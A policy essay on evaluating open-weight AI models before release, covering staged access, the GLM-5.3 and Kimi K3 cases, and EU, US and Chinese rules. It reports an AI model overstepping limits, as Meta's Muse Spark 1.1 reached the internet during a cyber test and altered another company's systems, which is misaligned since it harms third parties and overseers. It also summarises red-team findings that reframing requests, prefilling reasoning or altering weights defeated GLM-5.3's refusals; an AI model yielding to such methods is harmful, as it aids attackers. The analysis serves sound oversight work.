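A private inspection is more practical. AISI's technical staff rate careful choice of training data and audits with full access among the most important techniques for managing open-weight models, and an inspector could combine the two. The inspector could rerun the filter, read samples of the removed text and, most usefully, fine-tune the model on that text to see how quickly the ability returns. The developer already has the text, so this test avoids an attacker's main expense. However, OpenAI did not include such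 a test in its study of gpt-oss. The inspector could then publish how many tokens the fine-tuning took and what it cost in dollars, without releasing any of the text.

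## Can access be widened in stages, with evaluation before the weights go public?

Auditors can run most of their tests while a model's weights are still private. Searching with gradients, altering activations and fine-tuning the model on text its developer filtered out all require access to the weights, but not public release. A developer could therefore give auditors access first, widen access gradually, and publish the weights only if the results are good enough.

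### Do auditors need publication at all?

Under structured access, chosen people work closely with a model while the developer keeps the weights. There are several ways to arrange this:

- With private white-box access, auditors send their programs to the developer's machines and get back gradients or activations. The National Deep Inference Fabric already works this way for open-weight models.
- With hosted fine-tuning, customers train a model on a company's servers. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, which lets customers use their own data and training methods. The company can monitor them and revoke their access.
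- In a secure facility, auditors work directly on the weights in a guarded room or on an isolated network, and cannot copy anything out.
- Legal protection helps researchers whom nobody invited. Companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to defeat safeguards, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak risks losing an account or facing a lawsuit. In a "safe harbour", the company promises not to punish research done in good faith.

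The main drawback of structured access is that the developer decides who gets in. Alibaba had little reason to invite anyone to document what its Qwen models withhold about Tiananmen Square. Because the weights were public, Casademunt and colleagues chose that question themselves and published what they found without needing an invitation.

An auditor whom the developer chooses may hope for more work from it. The contract may let the developer decide which version the auditor sees and for how long, and whether the findings are published. A developer could also hire several auditors and quote only the favourable ones. An audit done this way may still be unbiased, but outsiders can't easily tell. An independent body could choose the auditors instead, and the contract could let them publish without the developer's approval, except for details that would help an attacker.

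Even a fair private audit involves few people and ends after a few weeks, while researchers can study published weights for years. But auditors should still look for dangerous abilities in private first, even when the developer intends to publish, because a bad result can still stop publication.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model whose largest version had 1.5 billion weights. In February it published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published bigger versions over the following months and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other researchers had already published a copy of similar size in August, which shows that a staged release can delay a capability only until somebody else releases it.

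In February 2023, Meta gave the LLaMA weights to researchers who applied and were approved. About a week later, somebody posted them on the forum 4chan. Vetting can fail even if nearly every recipient keeps the weights private. If 500 people receive a file and each independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance that nobody does is 0.995^500, or about 8%.

Tse and colleagues list "controlled download for approved users" among the alternatives to full publication. LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta shared them with approved researchers, so developers should assume that any weights released this way will eventually become public. Remote access and secure facilities are safer because the recipients never hold a copy.

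### The stages Thinking Machines proposes

In July 2026 Thinking Machines proposed widening access to a model in steps, each of which should produce evidence for deciding on the next:

| Who gets access | What the stage should reveal or achieve |
|---|---|
| Selected defenders, using the hosted model | Which weaknesses the model can find in their systems, early enough to fix them |
| Vetted defenders, fine-tuning the hosted model | Whether they can turn it into tools that detect and block attacks |
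| Vetted safety researchers, with white-box access | How the safeguards fail, and how capable the model is without them |
| The public, through a monitored service | How people try to misuse it |

Early access for defenders is modelled on Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Thinking Machines cites the winners of the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, as an example of what defenders can do with fine-tuning. The winners fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Thinking Machines also compares white-box research to crash-testing cars.

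Monitored public access probably provides less information about the most serious misuse than any other stage. A careful criminal who knows that the weights will be released has no reason to reveal a plan to a company that keeps records. A month with few incidents on the hosted service would therefore show little about what such people will do with a downloaded copy, though it would show more about careless users and common jailbreaks.

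Early access also favours organisations that a developer already knows. A large software company is likely to get an invitation, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not. Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders learn by using capable models, but that every widening of access lets in more people who could misuse them. It adds that the stages must move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date.

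The company does not see the stages as a fixed sequence that always ends in publication. A model it withholds now could become safe to publish once defences improve. But it has not said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would pause the process. It plans to publish these "stop conditions", although it has already released Inkling's weights. Its preference for hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate stage also suits its business, because it sells that service.

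### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues offer a way to decide which models need such stages. Their framework, written jointly by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green: the risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have modified | Publish the weights with documentation and the usual safety measures |
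| Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or host the model while deciding about the weights |
| Red: the model crosses a "red line", such as one for cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

If a model turns out to belong in the red zone only after publication, the framework leaves the response to websites, companies and defenders.

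The framework sets lower limits on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because open-weight models lack a host's controls and a single release reaches everyone from ordinary users to well-funded teams.

Suppose, for illustration, that a society will tolerate 10 units of expected harm a year from a model, and that a host's controls prevent 80% of the harm it could cause. A hosted model reaches the limit when it could cause 50 units without controls, because 50 × 0.2 = 10. An open-weight model, which lacks those controls, reaches it at 10. If the host's controls prevented only 20%, the hosted model would reach the limit at 12.5, and there would be little reason to treat the two differently. A lower threshold for open-weight models is therefore justified only to the extent that hosted safeguards work, as Tse and colleagues partly concede.

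A model's colour rating also depends on how well a society can withstand attacks. The same model could be yellow while hospitals run unpatched software and green once they have patched it. Besides allowing time for testing, staged release can therefore make a model less dangerous to publish by giving society time to strengthen its defences.

Moving from yellow to green is the difficult step. A yellow model is tolerable mostly because access to it is restricted, which ends when the weights go public, and its trained refusals are unlikely to last long either. Before release, therefore, either the model's abilities must be lastingly reduced or defenders must be better prepared. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" and specifies no test result that would settle the decision. That leaves much to the developer's discretion, and Z.ai, which helped write the framework, releases powerful open-weight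 models itself.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that selected partners would get access first, and that Z.ai planned to release the model publicly in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

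The concern was hacking. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it increased the training that follows a model's main training, and called this ability "emergent". But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks. Z.ai must therefore have expected the model to get better at hacking, even if the speed surprised it. It could have set a limit during that training, well before the launch.

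Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and that Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets towards turning a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5 and 24.4% for the earlier GLM-5.2. The two GLM models share a base model, so the later training alone more than doubled the score.

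Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. It planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Of these measures, only the trained refusals apply to a downloaded copy.

The weights came out about two weeks after the launch. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still make organisations register to use their most capable models for security exploits.

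noze's *GLM-5.3* describes the main model's licence as nearly identical to the permissive MIT licence, with one added condition for businesses that sell other people access to run or fine-tune models. It expressly allows users to fine-tune the model and make new versions. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has the ordinary MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the main model 94,403 times. The added condition concerns hosting companies, so it does nothing to hinder an attacker who runs the model privately.

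Z.ai's model card has scores for 16 benchmarks, three of them on cyber operations, and detailed notes on how the company ran most of the 16. It has no results from the safety review. Readers can't learn from it what the partners tested, whether anyone tried removing the refusals, how many flaws the partners fixed, or what finding would have kept the weights private.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release and write that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They cite Z.ai's own statement of 14 August, which predates the release of the weights and so can establish what the company intended to do, but not whether it did it.

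Z.ai still had a reasonable case for what it did. It argued that advanced defensive tools should also reach smaller security teams and open-source developers, rather than stay under the control of a few closed-model companies. It announced a programme to audit selected open-source projects and give their defenders access. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in supports the argument. But two weeks is little time for a volunteer to receive a report, write a fix and get users to install it.

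### What Anthropic found afterwards

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the model produced complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (about 12%), compared with 56 (about 14%) for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance. Z.ai's score of 54.4% on the same benchmark is higher because it includes partial progress.

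On a harder internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that Kimi K3 scored zero. In another experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack in eight hours. The work took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices.

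The researchers also measured how often GLM-5.3 would go along with harmful cyber requests:

| What the testers did | How often the model engaged |
|---|---|
| Made an openly malicious request | It refused |
| Presented the work as an authorised security exercise | 64% |
| Wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it | 92% |
| Changed the weights to suppress refusals | 100% |

ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* cautions that these figures come from different test conditions and don't mean the safeguards fail every time. It also reports that changing the weights took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost about $4,400. Refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests fell to roughly 2%, 3% and 12%. The altered model did as well as before on science tests and lost only a few percentage points on some cyber tests. According to Kumari, several other developers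 published altered versions within days of the launch, so many users would not have to pay the $4,400.

Fasano and colleagues' comparison with Claude, which resisted these attacks, is fair for the prompts. The last row has no equivalent for Claude, because users can't change its weights.

Anthropic sells closed models and, according to Tom's Hardware, is considering a stock-market listing, so it gains if customers and governments distrust open weights. But other testers broadly support its findings on capability. In September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet and put it about four months behind the leading American models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes a later study by Irregular, a security research firm, in which GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least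 once and refused no offensive task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

None of Anthropic's safeguard tests required public weights or more than two weeks. Rewording a request takes minutes, and 64 processors could supply 2,200 processor-hours of computing in about a day and a half. Without the results of Z.ai's review, outsiders can't tell whether the company didn't run such tests before publishing the weights or ran them and published anyway.

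Publishing the weights also made possible an audit that Z.ai would have been unlikely to invite. Anthropic, a competitor, could download the model, examine it in detail and publish the results. But by then anyone else could download it too, so the findings could only help defenders prepare.

### Kimi K3 and the government test

Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, UK AISI and CAISI tested the model's cyber abilities and published the results on 23 July.

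| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated network | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the US models' exact ExploitBench score, which they reached with their outer safeguards switched off. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

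K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it and gave it initial access. But one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The K3 assessment was quick, independent and public, while GLM-5.3's review either lacked these qualities or was never shown to have them. But the K3 assessment was also narrow. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. They reported no tests of biological risks and no fine-tuning.

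The lack of fine-tuning matters because K3's low score may not reflect its limits. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's models, which block advanced hacking requests, so K3 saw few examples of such work. This is speculation that depends on an unproven accusation. But if K3 lacks practice more than general ability, further training could raise its score considerably. Z.ai achieved such a gain with GLM-5.3, going from 24% to 54% without changing the base model. An outsider would need much of Z.ai's skill and computing power to do the same with K3, but testing the hosted K3 could not have ruled that out.

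The assessment could in principle have changed Moonshot's decision, because the weights were still private. But the company had already announced a deadline, and the institutes made no recommendation about the release. The findings could also support either choice. Moonshot had reason for caution because K3 was better at these tasks than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, and reason to go ahead because K3 was far behind the best closed models. Nobody had said beforehand which comparison would count, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

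The test still came earlier than the one for GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) completed on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the model's weights on 16 June.

### When a stage is more than a delay

Before outside testing was over, Z.ai and Moonshot both announced roughly when they would publish their weights. A fixed date gives testers and defenders some time, but it means the developer has decided to release the model before seeing the test results that should inform that decision. It would be better to announce which tests the model must pass and let the release date depend on the results.

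Defenders need more time than testers. The K3 assessment took at most a week and covered little, while CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2 was ready after about three weeks. With private access to the weights from the first day, testers could probably examine both the hosted model and a tampered version within a month. For defenders, a two-week stage adds only about an eighth to a four-month lead over open models, the low end of UK AISI's estimate. A longer stage helps only if the partners are fixing flaws and the developer reports their progress.

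The developer should not be able to dismiss testers for giving an unwelcome answer. Government institutes meet that requirement better than business partners do, though a government may have its own reasons to favour domestic companies. Testers should also publish their results before the weights come out, so other experts have time to challenge a weak test. They can report scores, costs and the access they had without describing how to carry out an attack.

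A stop condition has to be specific enough for outsiders to see whether the model met it. "We will publish when it is safe" is too vague, because the developer can declare any result safe. A usable condition would specify the test, the model version, the budget for modifying the model and the result that stops the release.

A threshold for withholding the weights also has to allow for chance. Suppose a developer promises to withhold them if a modified model completes the simulated network attack in at least three of ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 30% would be cleared for release about 38% of the time. If the threshold were at least ten successes in 50 runs, that model would be cleared only 4% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 10% would be withheld by mistake about 2% of the time. A full run with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so 50 runs would cost $2,300, and expense is a weak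 reason to run only ten.

The developer also has to say what happens if a competitor publishes an equally capable model first. If the condition for release limits only the risk that the release adds, it may be met as soon as the competitor publishes. If the condition limits what the model can do, regardless of what else is available, the weights stay private, and the developer bears the commercial cost while attackers use the competitor's model. Either choice is defensible, but a developer that waits until then to choose will be under pressure to publish. The developer can also abandon its own condition unless a law gives someone else the power to delay a release.

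## Who can require an evaluation before an open release?

The European Union requires developers to evaluate the most capable open-weight models and can fine them if they don't. The US government tests new models only when their developers agree, and in August 2026 it left open-weight models out of its main testing programme. China has binding rules for AI services, but they deal mostly with content. Neither the EU nor the US requires official approval before a developer publishes a model's weights.

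### What the EU AI Act requires of open models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights typically takes about that much computing. The rules cover companies outside the EU, and offering a model for download in the EU counts as putting it on the market.

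The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, exempts a developer from some duties if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly those as capable as the most advanced models:

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
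|---|---|---|
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data, using an official template | Yes | Yes |
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft | No | Yes |

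The Commission says the exemption recognises that open models support research and are already transparent. That is a reasonable argument for sparing small developers some paperwork, but a poor one for letting a very capable model go untested, because people can misuse a model even when outsiders understand it well.

The Commission also says the licence must allow use, modification and distribution "without monetisation". Kimi K3's licence restricts some commercial use, so it probably does not meet this requirement. In that case, Moonshot would owe the full documentation even if K3 posed no systemic risk.

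The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is 6 × the number of weights the model uses for each token × the number of training tokens. The largest OLMo-2 model has 32 billion weights and 4.6 trillion training tokens, so its estimated total is about 9 × 10^23, roughly a tenth of the threshold. A hypothetical model that used 40 billion weights per token and trained on 45 trillion tokens would just exceed the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25.

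A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission should usually hear about such a model well before its release. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power is less useful for open-weight models, because a developer below the threshold doesn't have to notify anyone and the panel may not see the model until anyone can download it.

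### What the developer must test, and what the Commission can do about it

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and must carry out and document adversarial testing. The Commission's summary doesn't mention fine-tuning. But research since 2025 has shown how much a prompt-only test can miss, so a developer would struggle to defend such a test as state of the art for a model that anyone can modify.

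A developer can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model. A developer that rejects the code has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

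Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider, with duties of their own, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes this threshold as indicative and says the new duties cover only the modification. If the computing used for the original is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

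Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing than the rule's limit. Anthropic's researchers needed about 2,200 processor-hours to suppress GLM-5.3's refusals. At 10^15 operations a second per processor, that is about 8 × 10^21 operations, or 0.24% of the limit for a model with systemic risk. Someone who publishes an altered copy may break other laws, but this rule would not require them to evaluate it. Only the original developer is likely to be required to evaluate the model, which is another reason for it to test modified versions before release.

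Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Such an order could keep the weights private if it came before publication, but after that it could only remove the developer's own download page.

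Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines on these rules are not legally binding, so a company could challenge the one-third rule or the meaning of "open-source" before the EU's Court of Justice.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

In 2024, NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, advised the government to gather evidence about open-weight models. It recommended standardising audits of AI models and, "if appropriate", compelling developers to undergo them. Congress has not passed a law requiring such audits.

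Instead, the US government has relied on agreements with developers. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that five leading American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would let CAISI test their models before release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, but it had no permanent legal standing.

President Trump signed an executive order on pre-release testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified set of tests to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly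 does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Officials excluded open-weight models in a separate framework, which they showed to companies on 4 August; the order itself doesn't exclude them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source and includes a statement that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

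Reuters' account, in The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, describes an exemption from US tests for open-weight models in general, and gives Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama as examples. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* presented it too narrowly, as an exemption for Chinese developers.

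The framework would have worked poorly for Chinese models anyway, because it depends on developers' cooperation. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The exclusion matters more for American developers, who had more reason to take part.

The administration may reverse the exclusion. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering it. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) later cited a WIRED report that the White House planned to include open models once they reached the frontier. The White House had not published a threshold for that or a revised text, according to *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей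 до релиза* (2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the original framework was still secret.

The threshold could determine whether the change has any effect. If "frontier" means the level of the best closed model at the time, an open-weight model that always trails by a few months might never qualify, however dangerous it became. If "frontier" means a fixed level, such as that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, open models will soon reach it, and GLM-5.3 has already come close on some tests of exploit development.

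The exclusion does not stop the government from testing open models outside the framework, as CAISI (now called CAISSI) did with Kimi K3. But the centre's position has weakened. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. A secret test might still persuade a developer to wait, but outsiders could not check the results and defenders would get no warning.

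Britain's AISI also depends on developers' cooperation, which the US government can discourage. In October, The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relayed a report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give AISI early access to their models, then withdrawn the request. The president's AI task force had just said that developers must report security incidents. That requirement may help after something goes wrong, but it doesn't make anyone test a model before releasing it.

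### State laws and proposals in Congress

California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a new model. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

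The law covers open weights because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. But the developer chooses the tests and decides which results are acceptable, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places similar duties on large developers.

Congress may change who can require an evaluation. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Democratic rewrite of the FRONTIER Act. The rewrite would override only weaker state laws and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the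 deployment of catastrophically risky models.

### China's rules and interests

China's 2023 measures on generative AI services apply to open and closed models, and require a security assessment of any service that could influence public opinion. Özcan and colleagues say the measures deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected abilities. The required evaluation therefore mostly concerns what a chatbot tells the public, rather than whether it can break into a company's network. The censorship in Qwen and DeepSeek models suggests that developers take the content rules seriously.

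TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes an AI safety governance framework. The framework is guidance, not law, so it can shape what developers consider normal but doesn't by itself give officials the power to block a release.

The Chinese government's attitude to openness is mixed. The day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Wire China notes that he warned in the same speech about how AI was advancing, and suggests that limits on open weights may now be necessary. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese developer can hold back weights for safety reasons, but it doesn't show that Beijing will require developers to do so.

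Beijing also has reasons to avoid strict tests. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report that calls China's cheap open models a "deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". The report comes from American politicians with an interest in portraying China as a threat. But even without such a strategy, Chinese companies have won many foreign users by releasing capable models quickly, and a slow approval process would put that advantage at risk.

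### Should open and closed models face the same tests?

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter defending open weights, including Microsoft, Mistral AI and Palantir, argued mainly against prohibition. They acknowledged that the models have "real and distinct risks", CBS News reported. They also argued that open weights keep the benefits of AI from being "concentrated in a few hands", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. A company could hold these views and still support testing before release. The disagreement starts when a model fails a test that can block publication, because the test then prohibits that model's release.

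Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Guillaume Princen, the company's head of international business, says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Developers do have less control over a model after releasing its weights, but a small open-weight model may be far less dangerous than a powerful hosted one. Mandatory reviews would burden Anthropic's competitors, though its own models would have to pass them too.

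Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, objects that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished. A law that listed particular benchmarks would probably go out of date quickly. The EU's approach is less vulnerable to this objection because it requires state-of-the-art testing and leaves the details to a code that can change.

The case for treating open and closed models equally is clearest when a company publishes the weights of a new version of a model it had kept closed. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cyber test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the August framework, doing so would have removed the new model from the government's tests, even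 though it would also make a similar fault harder to correct.

MacCarthy is less convincing when he says that the ease of removing safeguards is no reason to treat open models differently, since people can remove them from closed models too. Distillation, one of his examples, produces a new model, which may be less capable, and leaves the closed one unchanged. His other example, fine-tuning a closed model, usually requires the host's permission. It makes sense to apply the same rule to both kinds of model, but an open-weight model also needs testing with its safeguards removed.

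In August, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on permanent testing of the most advanced American models. They warned against opaque restrictions on American systems while Chinese alternatives look cheaper and more predictable. Uren reports that 60% of American token requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models in August, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are probably more price-conscious than average, so this isn't a national market share. But the figure does show that many users can switch easily, and a testing rule that applied only to American developers would give them another reason to switch.

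The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American developers the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This voluntary arrangement could make testing more common without a general licensing system, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers or any American developer that didn't want the protection.

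### Enforcing a failed test

A government that requires tests also needs a way to deal with a developer that refuses them or publishes a model that failed. MacCarthy proposes banning such models and enforcing the ban through download sites and cloud companies. Each of these points of control has gaps:

| Who has to obey | What this can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, before release | Publication itself | Developers beyond the government's reach |
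| Download sites such as Hugging Face | Easy access to the model and its altered versions | File-sharing networks, foreign sites and copies people already have |
| Cloud companies | Running very large models on rented machines | Private hardware, foreign clouds and customers who hide what they run |
| Businesses that use the model | Ordinary commercial use | Criminals |

MacCarthy argues correctly that a ban can reduce harm even if some people still get the model. Many people who would download a modified model from a well-known site won't search for one on the dark web, and even fewer can run a model as large as Kimi K3 without renting machines. But he is wrong that people who want a banned model would have to get it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on a large cloud service. Some may already have a copy, and the LLaMA leak showed that weights can spread by other routes.

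Download sites have the most power in practice after a release, but removing one page is not enough. For example, a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 appeared after Runway withdrew the original. A site can automatically block exact copies by their fingerprints, but to catch altered versions it would have to compare the weights or test what each model does.

To check which model a customer uses, a cloud company may have to look inside the customer's system. This conflicts with the customer's privacy, since one reason to run an open-weight model is to keep confidential data away from outsiders. A government could ask for checks only on customers who rent enough processors to run the largest models, but this would miss small models with dangerous capabilities.

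Foreign developers are harder to regulate than domestic ones, but many of them want customers abroad. The EU can fine a company that sells its hosted service in Europe and may be able to collect. It has much less influence over a developer that only posts model weights online and has no European business. MacCarthy suggests requiring every developer to comply with US safety rules in order to access the American market. The large number of American users gives such a rule some force but also makes it expensive. Anysphere built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb and DoorDash also use Chinese open-weight models. Companies like these would bear part of the cost of a ban, but criminals abroad would not.

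MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Agreement would be most useful before a release, when the developer's own government can still stop it. If the US banned a Chinese model only after finding a dangerous ability in the published weights, the rest of the world could still download it.

### Small and academic developers

Testing can be expensive, and universities often publish models without expecting any revenue, so a rule that applied to every open release would stop some harmless ones. The EU largely avoids this by setting a computing threshold of 10^25 operations. Reaching it takes about 7 million processor-hours if each processor runs at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second. At the $2 an hour that Anthropic's GLM-5.3 experiment cost, that comes to about $14 million. A developer that can spend this much on one training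 run can probably afford a thorough evaluation, even one that costs $1 million. The largest OLMo-2 model is well below the threshold, and most people who fine-tune models will use far too little computing to fall under the one-third rule.

A computing threshold is a crude measure of danger, though. The open-weight biology models Evo 2 and ESM3-open work with genetic or protein sequences rather than ordinary language, so they don't meet the Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model, regardless of what they might help someone make. Image generators trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations can also cause serious harm, so the EU's duty to evaluate systemic risk would not normally apply to the kind of generator that offenders have used to make child abuse images.
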